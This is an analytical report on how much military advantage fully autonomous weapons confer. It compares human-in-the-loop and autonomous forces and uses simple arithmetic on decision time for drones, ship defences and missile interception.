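# How much military advantage fully autonomous weapons confer

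## What is full autonomy, and what should it be compared with?

Once a person activates it, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them, arguably met this definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis. Newer drones carry small computers that recognise objects in camera images, so they can search for many things besides radars.

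Governments have discussed fully autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms. Some strategists expect a force that lets machines decide to beat any force that waits for a person to decide. The larger the advantage, the more a state gives up by renouncing these weapons. Estimating that advantage requires defining full autonomy and choosing what to compare it with.

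### Who decides on the target

Most writers start from the definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" means attack). The directive dates from November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise it, but no revision had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian summary of reporting by the Washington Post.

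Full autonomy differs from having a human in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must choose or approve each target before the weapon attacks. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator falls asleep, only the weapon with a human on the loop will still attack.

The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected, which roughly matches a human in the loop. It calls a weapon with a human on the loop "operator-supervised" and counts it as a kind of autonomous weapon. That classification seems right for this report too, with one reservation. An operator-supervised weapon does not wait for a person to approve each attack, but it still needs a working radio link for the supervisor to be able to stop one.

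The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not oblige American forces to keep a human in the loop. The US government has described this standard as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the setting. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The policy instead put most proposals for autonomous weapons through a demanding review by senior officials.

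In the philosophical paper *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the Pentagon's wording an example of the "standard view", which the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. They want a definition that leaves open whether such weapons exist yet and whether anyone can control them. Britain's defence ministry, by contrast, set the bar so high in 2017 that almost nobody has autonomous weapons by its definition. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and then declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons.

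Lundgren and Wood also object to the standard view, because it is too broad. They make the same complaint about the definition that a UN expert group agreed in 2026. It closely follows the Pentagon's but adds that the weapon must be capable of attacking in a way that causes loss of life. Missile defences can meet that condition, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill people. Agreed wording doesn't settle individual cases anyway. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) find no accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether a given weapon is fully autonomous.

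### A mine, a ship's gun and a drone

A fully autonomous weapon need not be intelligent. A soldier buries a landmine and leaves, and it explodes under whoever steps on it. Lundgren and Wood note that landmines satisfy the standard definition, which doesn't mention AI and covers purely mechanical devices. No person chooses the victim, so on the question of who decides, mines belong with autonomous weapons. Still, one may feel that a pressure plate doesn't "select" anything, and a mine would fail Britain's 2017 definition.

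The US Navy's Phalanx is an automatic gun for a ship's close defence. Once a crew switches it to automatic, it finds and fires at incoming threats by itself, and the crew can switch it off again. Whether the off switch puts a human on the loop depends on how effective a supervisor's veto is in practice. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places Phalanx out of the loop (its term for weapons that act without human intervention once activated), on the ground that a person's ability to monitor and react is so much poorer than the machine's. The gun counts as autonomous either way, because nobody claims that a sailor approves each shot. Sources also differ on the term "semi-autonomous", which *Warfare* uses for weapons with a human on the loop and Just Security associates with a human in the loop.

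Drones with terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last stretch of flight to a target a person has already chosen, are harder to classify. On many drones in the war in Ukraine, AI takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If the operator marks a particular truck and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, a human is in the loop, even if the radio link fails immediately after the truck is marked.

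Weapons are harder to classify when the operator chooses something less specific than a single truck. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation which found that people steered the drone towards the station and software then appears to have picked the object to strike, probably some propane tanks. A person chose the target if it was the station, but the software chose it if it was the propane tanks. Just Security finds the same ambiguity in the directive's term "specific target group". If a brigade sends drones against a particular formation of battle tanks, and the tanks scatter to hide before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones can hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. Under the strict rule that a person must choose or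 approve each target, those drones would count as autonomous, and so would the Zaporizhzhia drone if the reporting is right.

The same weapon can also be fully autonomous or not, depending on its operating procedures. Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack.

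### What removing the decision could gain

In an attack, a force detects something, identifies it, tracks it, decides whether to attack, attacks, and checks the result. This series of steps is called the engagement cycle, though soldiers often call it the "kill chain". Software can speed up all the other steps while a person still decides whether to attack, so a faster cycle doesn't prove that the decision was automated.

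Taking the decision away from people as well could help a force in four ways, the most obvious being faster decisions. A person needs time to look at a picture, judge it and press a button. That delay hardly matters when the target is a vehicle that has been parked for an hour, but it may matter more than anything else when the target is a missile seconds away from a ship.

A fully autonomous weapon also needs no radio link. CSIS's July 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* describes the link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, since terrain, distance or jamming can cut it and leave a drone drifting or falling. Jamming is radio interference that cuts a weapon's link to its operator or blocks its satellite navigation. Terminal guidance already removes part of this weakness while a human still decides, because the link has to last only until someone has picked the target. Full autonomy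 adds a chance of a hit on flights where the link fails before then.

One person can direct many drones and still decide on every target, provided software does the flying and targets do not appear faster than the person can judge them. The need for a human decision limits the force only when targets appear faster than that. Manufacturers like to advertise more weapons per operator. Anduril speaks of "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator", and its operators still had to approve each Altius attack.

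The remaining gain is a smaller need for trained operators, who are slow to replace when they are killed or exhausted. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone (one that a pilot flies through its camera): the pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Giving that decision to a machine would free the commander, but the engineer would still have to fit the explosive. Software could take over much of the piloting while the commander still makes the decision, so a force could probably get most of this gain without full autonomy.

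Brittleness can offset these gains. A brittle system fails sharply when conditions differ from those its makers trained or tested it in. Software that recognises tanks reliably in summer fields might miss them under snow, or mistake a wooden decoy for a real one. The White House memorandum calls for the opposite quality, "robustness", which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A person who checks the picture before each attack will catch some of these failures, so removing that person can reduce the number of hits as well as increase it.

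### The comparison that counts

Three imaginary forces make it easier to keep the gains apart. They have the same number of drones, with the same airframes and warheads.

- Force A pilots its drones remotely, without AI.
- Force B has AI to help with navigation, recognition and terminal guidance, and a human decides on each target.
- Force C has the same AI and no human decision.

The advantage of full autonomy is what C achieves minus what B achieves. What B achieves minus what A achieves is the value of AI assistance, which a state can have while keeping a human in the loop.

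Suppose, with invented numbers, that force A is remotely piloted and hits with 20% of its drones, force B adds AI assistance and hits with 70%, and force C is fully autonomous and hits with 75%. Comparing C with A gives a gain of 55 percentage points, but 50 of those came from AI assistance and 5 from removing the human.

Many of the figures people quote for "autonomy" measure the difference between force B and force A, probably because force C is scarce. CSIS wrote that no one had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though the same paper also calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous. These statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" requires more than the directive's select-and-engage test, for instance that the machine also plans its own route and chooses how to strike. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the paper, still judged around the start of December 2026 that drones able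 to work with little or no human intervention fall short of their promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. Other figures don't measure autonomy at all. CSIS estimates that drones fly roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but that measures how far drones have displaced other weapons, and a typical mission there still has a pilot for each drone.

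Even a clean figure for C minus B needs some care, because an average doesn't show which flights produced the gain. The 5 points could come entirely from the one flight in ten on which jamming cut the link before anyone had picked a target. Force B hits nothing on those flights, so if the software on its own succeeds on half of them, force C gains 5 hits per hundred drones. In that case, force C's advantage would be zero where nobody is jamming and could be several times larger under much heavier jamming.

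Hit rates also leave out how many drones a force can launch. Suppose each force has 100 drones, ten operators and one hour. If each operator in force B can handle only four attacks in that hour, force B launches 40 drones and scores 28 hits. Force C launches all 100 and scores 75, a gap of 47. If software flies force B's drones and operators only approve targets, each operator can handle ten attacks. Force B then scores 70 hits, and the gap returns to 5. Comparing force C with a badly organised force B therefore credits full autonomy with gains that better software and staffing would have delivered without it.

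All this affects whether states keep their human-control commitments, which are laws, treaties or policies by which a state promises to keep human decisions over attacks. The Geneva talks of November 2026 produced no binding commitment of this kind. A state that keeps such a commitment still has force B, so by cheating it would gain only C minus B, less whatever it loses through the cheating itself. Cheating might be hard to detect if the forces differ only in an operating procedure, as they apparently did with Altius. A government will be strongly tempted to cheat if it believes it is giving up 55 points, but if it knows the figure is 5, it can make up the difference with more drones, since about 107 drones with a 70% hit rate score as many hits as force C's 100.

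## Why do some strategists expect machine speed to decide wars?

Some strategists expect that removing the human decision will gain a force far more than a few hits per hundred drones. They think combat will become too fast for people to decide in time, and that an army that still waits for them will lose.

### From Boyd's loop to hyperwar

Much of this thinking starts from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers call the OODA loop. Orienting means making sense of what one has seen. A fighter pilot sees an aircraft, works out that it is hostile and turning left, decides to cut inside the turn, and pulls the stick. By then the other pilot has moved, so the loop starts again. A pilot who completes the loop faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists.

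Boyd's loop covers much the same steps as the engagement cycle, but it describes a contest that depends on being faster than the opponent rather than a single attack.

In July 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. In a passage quoted by the American Security Project, they defined hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the loop. MeriTalk's *Does U.S. Have the AI Smarts for the Coming Hyperwar?* (2018) traces the word back at least to the Second World War, when it meant fighting in several theatres at once.

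Allen and Husain made their case through vignettes, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging Hyperwar Signals AI-Fueled, Machine-Waged Future of Conflict* (2017). The vignettes illustrate what they had in mind but aren't evidence that war will go that way, and Husain had a commercial interest in AI. In a later talk, *AI Will Change War* (2021), Allen and Husain said that AI "could" lead to hyperwar and would "eventually" minimise human control over most decisions, which leaves open whether hyperwar will happen and when humans would lose that control.

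### A singularity in Chinese military writing

The Chinese counterpart is the battlefield singularity, the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, expected it.

Kania's main passage on the singularity may describe one strategist's view rather than several. Her notes to it all cite a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. She quotes only his word for singularity, *qidian* (奇点), and paraphrases the rest. In her paraphrase, AI and the integration of people with machines speed up decisions and operations until the human mind cannot keep up. Machines become the main fighters, while people remain planners, administrators and commanders. Commanders still keep ultimate authority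 "on the loop", without taking part in each decision.

Kania did not present this as Chinese policy. She found no formal PLA strategy for AI and no agreed theory of AI in war, and thought it unlikely that the PLA had reached a consensus on taking humans out of the loop. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the science and technology commission under China's top military body, expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine. Kania still found it noteworthy that Chinese military writers discussed removing the human so openly, when the official American position opposed it.

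The game of Go seems to have shaped this thinking more than any war. In the spring of 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and the PLA held high-level seminars on the match. One commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But the match is a rather odd argument for speed, because Go players take turns and both see the whole board. AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, and moving faster would have helped it little.

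The broader idea of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI becomes central to military power, has since entered doctrine. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, dates this change to a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University. But in Mayer's account, the textbook's goal is to gain an advantage in decisions through machine intelligence and human–machine collaboration, which is much milder than Chen's singularity.

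Hopes for speed are still common in recent writing. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 articles that Chinese military journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. In one, Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote of "instant kills" and a shorter OODA loop. In another, two writers from an air defence brigade proposed a system that works a bit like a taxi app. It would publish a live list of targets, estimate the damage each available weapon could do, assign the strikes and complete the engagement cycle by itself. Commanders would no longer decide in advance which launcher strikes which target.

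### The argument in four steps

Chen, Allen and Husain differ in emphasis, but one can reconstruct a common argument:

1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. Machines decide faster than people.
3. People cannot keep pace.
4. So a side that keeps human decisions loses.

Engineers can measure whether machines decide faster than people, but no laboratory test can settle whether the faster side wins a war, because that depends on distance, supply, numbers and what the enemy does. The claim that people cannot keep pace mixes these two questions, since a person who needs ten seconds to decide is too slow for a fight that allows five seconds but fast enough for one that allows an hour.

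The conclusion about war holds only where the other three claims hold in the same fight. It also depends on the unstated premise that errors and enemy countermeasures do not cancel out the faster side's gains.

The "people" in the argument should be those of force B, who have the same AI and still decide on each attack. Much of the Chinese writing is about giving commanders such help, and making commanders faster is an argument for force B. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that the official newspaper *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of the 132 that dealt with military AI, 27 were on unmanned weapons and 40 were on military decision-making, where many writers hoped to make commanders faster.

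### Time that software cannot save

In a hypothetical strike, detection and planning take 3 minutes, a person takes 2 minutes to approve the attack, and a cruise missile takes 20 minutes to reach the target. Removing the person shortens the cycle from 25 minutes to 23, which matters if the target drives off after 24 minutes but not if it stays put. If the whole cycle took ten seconds and approval took eight of them, removing the person would cut it to two seconds. In general, the longer a weapon takes to reach its target, the less a faster decision helps.

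Moving and supplying forces makes the cycle much longer still. A decision to seize a town takes effect only when the brigades arrive with fuel and ammunition, and a computer that makes the decision an hour sooner doesn't speed up their trucks. Researchers at a PLA logistics university, cited by Wang and colleagues, make the same point against Chinese enthusiasts, calling the speed of supply a critical bottleneck for rapid strikes.

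Numbers can also beat quality, including speed. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes an example from a January 2026 RAND report about what happens once AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck. In the example, an air force of 950 cheap, simple drones defeats one of 300 autonomous fighters, even though the fighters can destroy nine enemy aircraft for every one they lose.

The mathematical model, which dates from around the First World War, appears to be Lanchester's square law. Under this law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500.

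The same law gives a rough estimate of how many extra drones would offset slower decisions. Suppose two forces have equally good drones, but each drone on the slower side needs 100 seconds per attack, 10 of which it spends waiting for a person's decision. Drones that do not wait attack 11% more often. Because a force's strength under this law grows with the square of its numbers, the slower side can offset this with about 5% more drones. If the wait takes up 80 of the 100 seconds, the faster drones attack five times as often, and the slower side needs 2.2 times as many drones. In general, where waiting takes up a share *w* of the cycle, the slower side needs 1/√(1 − *w*) times as many drones.

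This reasoning has limits, because the law assumes that every drone can reach every enemy and that losses build up gradually. If the first salvo settles the fight, the slower side may lose its drones before they fire, so speed is worth more than the formula suggests. In a dispersed fight, where few drones can join in at once, extra drones help less. Still, the reasoning shows why supporters of the argument from speed need to state what share of the cycle is spent waiting, which they rarely do.

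RAND's recommendations suggest that speed is not the decisive factor. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends, in a sentence quoted in MIT's notice of the report, that the US military look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Mission command means telling junior commanders what to achieve and letting them decide how. Faster decisions could help with several of these, but the list does not include them as a separate item.

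### What a machine decides

In *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) challenge the claim that machines decide faster, which sounds like the safest of the four steps. They break a decision into data about a situation, a prediction of what the data mean, a judgment of what to do given one's goals and values, and an action. Machine learning has made the prediction quick and easy. Software can report within a fraction of a second that an object in a camera image is 92% likely to be a tank, but that percentage doesn't settle whether destroying it is worth the risk to the ambulance parked beside it, which is a matter of judgment.

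When one input becomes easier to get, the inputs used with it become more valuable, as cheap cars made good roads more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to raise the value of reliable data and clear judgment, which are both scarce in war. Enemies will attack both, for instance by feeding the software false pictures. A force that completes the decision loop in a second will still waste its missiles if it fires at a fake convoy. Goldfarb and Lindsay forecast uncertainty, organisational friction and "chronic controversy", with people mattering more than before.

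A supporter of full autonomy can fairly reply that people can exercise judgment in advance. The crew of a Phalanx gun judge the situation when they switch it to automatic, and the gun then only has to predict which objects are incoming missiles. This works when the type of target is nearly enough to decide whether to fire, as with almost anything that flies fast towards a warship at wave height. It works much less well at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where the value and harm of a strike depend on who is there. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore have a strong case against replacing human armies with robot ones, but a weaker case against machines that decide within narrow limits set by people.

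Wang and colleagues also think existing AI is well suited to observing and orienting, such as finding and classifying targets. But they think tactical decisions may require what they call robust world models, meaning internal representations of physics, cause and effect, and social and ethical risks. They found that AI in late 2025 lacked these, though they allowed that some targeting actions are clear enough for a machine. AI has improved quickly since then, so this limit may already be looser, but someone would still have to decide what a strike is for, however good the models became.

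### Whether people can keep pace

People are plainly too slow for some kinds of combat. Kania pointed out in 2017 that air defences and ships' defences against ballistic missiles were already highly automated, and she thought it inevitable that keeping a human fully in the loop would sometimes become a liability. Believers in the singularity also have to assume that the rest of war will become as fast as missile defence.

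Competition could be one way that machine speed comes to decide wars. Takagi reports a *PLA Daily* argument that only AI will be able to defeat AI, just as AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, beat AlphaGo. But AlphaZero could play millions of games under the exact rules of Go, and nobody has a simulator of the next war that is anywhere near as accurate. Another Chinese article in Takagi's survey raises the related objection that an AI that relearns within minutes or seconds, to keep up with a changing battlefield, would need so much computing power that only quantum computers could supply it.

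Chen's picture is also awkward because he keeps commanders on the loop after the singularity, with ultimate authority. If a fight is too fast for a commander to approve an attack, it will usually be too fast for the commander to veto one. The commander could still start the machines, set their limits, and stop them some time later. That may be meaningful command, but "ultimate authority" suggests control over each attack.

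### Doubts inside the Chinese military

Some of the best objections to machine speed come from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), supposedly the force that believes in it most. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes the technological obstacles Chinese experts see to intelligentized warfare. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the study, it draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, whose authors included PLA officers, defence engineers and academics.

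A recurring worry is the shortage of suitable training data. *PLA Daily* writers cited by Takagi note that machine learning usually needs large sets of labelled examples, while intercepted signals and reconnaissance pictures arrive without labels. Enemies also use camouflage and decoys. The shortage is especially bad under water, where sensors detect little, and in complex air combat, according to journal articles that Wang and colleagues cite. The PLA also lacks recent combat experience from which to collect examples. Its researchers propose filling the gap with simulated data, which helps only to the extent that the simulation resembles the actual war.

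Chinese writers warn that biased training data could make weapons malfunction, that AI will make errors no human would think to look for, and that officers may stop considering anything the software doesn't show them. Two of them wrote in 2024 that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without lifting it. Some *PLA Daily* articles conclude that humans must stay in the loop and will remain in control of the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

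Takagi attributes the PLA's persistence despite these problems to a belief that AI will create new forms of war in which they no longer matter. One article compares the problems to the horse manure of early twentieth-century London, which seemed hopeless until cars replaced the horses. Takagi instead compares the belief to that of the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers, who in the 1920s expected bombing alone to win wars. In the Second World War, no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone.

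The PLA's centralised command could make it either more or less willing to adopt autonomous weapons. Kania describes senior PLA commanders who dislike delegating and sometimes bypass several levels to direct small units themselves. Such commanders might welcome machines as a way around subordinates they don't trust. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. An army gains more from automating decisions if its officers make them badly. But leaders who won't hand authority to a colonel may not hand it to software either, and Kania thought this could hold the PLA back from full autonomy. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suspects that centralised decision-making may even limit how much the PLA gets out of AI that only advises.

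The surveys disagree about how much Chinese writers worry about the risks of unmanned weapons. Takagi found writers worried about the weapons getting out of control and about unintended escalation, and many of the experts in Bresnick's sample also feared escalation. Wang and colleagues found little attention to either danger in the newer material. This may be because the journals they sampled focus heavily on engineering, or because the subject has become less welcome in print. It would be rash to treat any of these samples as the opinion of the PLA.

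Published writing is also a poor guide to what an army can do. Nouwens (2025) judges in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Wang and colleagues found many reports of Chinese units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, but they found only conceptual discussion of speeding up the OODA loop, with no concrete application or published result. The closest thing to an application was a January 2026 programme on Chinese state television about tests at a military university, in which one operator could control more than 200 drones as they flew in formation and divided tasks such as reconnaissance.

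## Where does removing the human make a force faster?

For some fights, one can use distances and speeds to estimate how much of the engagement cycle a human decision takes up. Removing that decision makes a ship's response to a fast missile much faster but barely speeds up most planned strikes.

### A formula for the gain

If an engagement cycle lasts *T* seconds and the human decision takes *h* of them, removing the decision shortens the cycle to *T* − *h* seconds. The force then completes it *T*/(*T* − *h*) times as fast.

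The same ratio applies to a ship that has *T* seconds before a missile hits it. The Earth's curvature hides a missile flying 4 metres above the water from a radar at 20 metres until the missile is about 27 km away. The missile then arrives in 90 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 30 seconds if it flies at 900 metres per second. If a person takes 10 seconds to approve firing, the ship has 80 seconds to shoot at the slower missile and 20 to shoot at the faster one. Removing the person gives the ship 1.125 times as long to shoot at the slower missile and 1.5 times as long to shoot at the faster one.

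If a strike takes 30 minutes from detection to impact, including 20 seconds for a person's approval, removing the person makes the cycle 1,800/1,780 times as fast, or about 1% faster.

The formula leaves out the time the software takes to decide. That time is close to zero for a computer that aims a gun, but if the software needs *m* seconds, the gain falls to *T*/(*T* − *h* + *m*). Replacing a person who takes ten seconds with a language model that also takes ten saves no time.

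Removing the human decision increases shooting time by a larger proportion when there are other unavoidable delays. If the ship's radar and computers need 5 seconds to confirm the fast missile's path, the crew has 25 seconds to shoot without a human decision and 15 with one, and the ratio of the two times rises from 1.5 to 1.67.

Extra time also helps only if it allows another shot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ship needs 12 seconds to launch an interceptor and see whether it hit, and that each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. Removing the human decision gives the ship 30 seconds instead of 20, which is enough for two attempts instead of one and cuts the chance that the missile gets through from 30% to 9%. But if each attempt takes 16 seconds, the ship gets one attempt either way and gains nothing.

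### Converting speed into numbers

Lanchester's square law, which follows from a simple model of a fight, can convert these gains in speed into equivalent numbers of units. In the model, the first side has *A* units that each destroy *a* enemy units per minute, and the second side has *B* units that each destroy *b*. The first side then loses *bB* units per minute and the second loses *aA*.

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the fight. If it starts above zero, the second side runs out of units first, and if it starts at zero, the sides are evenly matched. A side whose units work 1.5 times as fast is therefore evenly matched with an enemy that has about 22% more units (√1.5 times as many). The 1.125-fold gain is equivalent to having about 6% more units, and the 1% gain in the half-hour strike is equivalent to having about half a percent more, or roughly one extra drone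 for every 180.

This holds only if each unit can reach every enemy, knows where the survivors are, and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one. Both sides must also fight to the end. If 100 drones meet 100 equally good ones that work 1.5 times as fast, then in the model 58 of the faster side survive and none of the slower. Even the 1% gain leaves the faster side with 11 survivors and the slower side with none. In a real battle, luck would matter far more than a 1% difference, and the losing commander would probably withdraw long before losing every drone.

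A ship shooting at a missile is in a different kind of fight, where what matters is how many shots it can fire before the missile arrives. That number is the number of launchers multiplied by their rate of fire and the time available. With 20 seconds instead of 30, the ship needs 50% more launchers to fire as many shots. A warship has little spare deck space for them, so a navy will find it harder to make up for slow decisions with numbers than an army with a large stock of cheap drones will.

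### Ships that defend themselves

Navies accepted this reasoning decades ago. The U.S. Navy says production of the Phalanx gun began in 1978, and calls the gun the only deployed weapon of its type that can do everything by itself, from searching for a target to checking whether it was destroyed. *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a General Dynamics OTS sales brochure, contains the same claim, but makers of rival guns might well dispute it.

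Phalanx has a manual mode as well as an automatic one. In manual mode, the computer identifies the threat and recommends firing, and an operator at a control panel fires the gun. A crew can turn the same gun from force B into force C in the earlier comparison by changing its mode. Firing it in both modes at identical targets would directly measure the advantage of full autonomy. If any navy has done so, the results don't seem to be public.

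A faster decision may not let a gun like this fire any sooner. Suppose it can hit a missile only within 2 km. A missile flying at 900 metres per second crosses that distance in 2.2 seconds, in which the gun, at its higher rate of 4,500 rounds per minute, fires about 165 rounds. That is too short for a person to spend ten seconds studying a screen. But if the ship's radar picks up the missile 27 km away, the crew has almost 28 seconds before it comes within the gun's range, and can spend ten of them deciding without delaying the gun.

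The automatic mode therefore matters most when the radar detects a missile late or when several arrive together. It can also matter when a longer-range interceptor has just missed. Ammunition is another limit. According to the brochure, the magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds at the higher rate of fire, and then somebody has to reload it.

Larger American warships also carry Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the navy's ships, says Aegis cuts the time from detection to engagement to seconds, but in its description operators still select the weapon. CNA, a research organisation that works for the navy, reports in *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* that Aegis can also defend a ship automatically.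 Much of the speed evidently comes from automating detection, tracking and calculation, so force B can have it too.

### Who switches the machine on

The captain sets the rules for choosing a mode before a missile appears, in standing instructions called battle orders. Navy training slides in the Federation of American Scientists' *BATTLE ORDERS* prompt captains to consider how much latitude to release weapons they will give the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on watch. The slides also suggest writing down engagement criteria and planned responses.

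The crew then enters some of these rules into the combat system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' technical manuals, describes a function that lets people manually enter "doctrine" to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions. A hypothetical rule could cover any object flying straight at the ship, faster than 250 metres per second and at an altitude below 30 metres. Such a rule lets the captain decide the previous afternoon instead of in the last 30 seconds, with time to think but without knowing exactly what will turn up.

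The crew may also get some warning before the missile appears. If an attack aircraft's radar stops sweeping the sky and starts following one ship, a launch is probably imminent. A captain who has been tracking that aircraft for ten minutes can choose a weapon and alert the crew before a missile appears. *h* then includes only the part of the decision left when the missile appears.

CNA rates local defence at sea as one of the less risky uses of autonomy, because a warship defending itself from missiles is unlikely to hit bystanders. The risk rises as the list of targets grows. According to the US Navy, the current Phalanx can also shoot at helicopters, drones and small fast boats, and a small fast boat may belong to a fisherman. Boats are also much slower than missiles, so removing the human helps least against the targets that most need a second look. A boat approaching at 20 metres per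 second from 4 km away takes 200 seconds to arrive, and skipping a ten-second decision gains the ship only about 5% more time.

### Rockets, shells and sleeping soldiers

A land-based version of Phalanx, known as C-RAM, shoots at incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, according to the undated web page *CIWS Phalanx Tests*. It has about as little time as the version at sea. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees that lands *R* metres away would stay in the air for √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a mortar 4 km away, that is about 29 seconds. As with the fast missile, a ten-second human decision takes about a third of the flight, and removing it gives the weapon about 1.5 times as long to shoot.

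Intercepting shells also suits automation because shells cannot change course. A computer that has tracked the first part of the arc can work out where the shell will land and whether anyone is there. It cannot predict an aircraft's path with the same certainty, and a soldier in the control room may know that a friendly helicopter is due.

A base has more time to respond to drones than to shells. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked in a 2026 podcast who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers on the base sleep. A small drone that flies at 30 metres per second and comes into view 3 km away takes 100 seconds to arrive, so removing a ten-second decision lengthens the time available to shoot by only 11%. Michael's laser would mainly reduce staffing, because nobody would have to stay alert at the controls all night. That would be useful,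 but a sentry with a good alarm might provide most of the same protection.

Automatic air defence is already old and widespread, so it would be odd to count it as an advantage for the next force that abandons human control. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among systems that can select and attack targets under defined conditions. Patriot, an American air-defence missile, shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) catalogues automation in 28 air defence systems and cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 89 states operate air defences. Not all of those states have systems with a fully automatic mode, and Bode and Watts do not consider the systems completely autonomous, since an operator remains in control.

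### Ninety seconds to stop a hypersonic missile

Michael gave a more dramatic example in the same podcast while defending the Pentagon's side of a dispute over limits on military AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In the example, the United States has only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. It concerns Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump plans to build partly in orbit. According to Pirate Wires, Michael also said that AI might tell a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to use.

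People can make many decisions in 90 seconds. If an officer needs 10 of those seconds, removing the officer gives the defence 1.125 times as long to act, the same gain as for the slow anti-ship missile. If the decision takes 45 seconds, removing the officer gives the defence twice as long, and if it takes 60, three times as long. If it takes all 90, a force that waits for the decision has no time left to fire. The example therefore supports full autonomy only if the human decision is slow, for instance because the officer has to telephone a superior, and shortening that call might gain nearly as much time as removing the officer.

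At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 150 km in 90 seconds. A 10,000 km flight from China would take more than an hour and a half at that speed, so the 90 seconds can't be the whole flight. If the figure reflects late detection, better sensors would help far more than faster decisions. Detecting the missile at 300 km instead of 150 km would add 90 seconds, while removing a ten-second decision would add ten.

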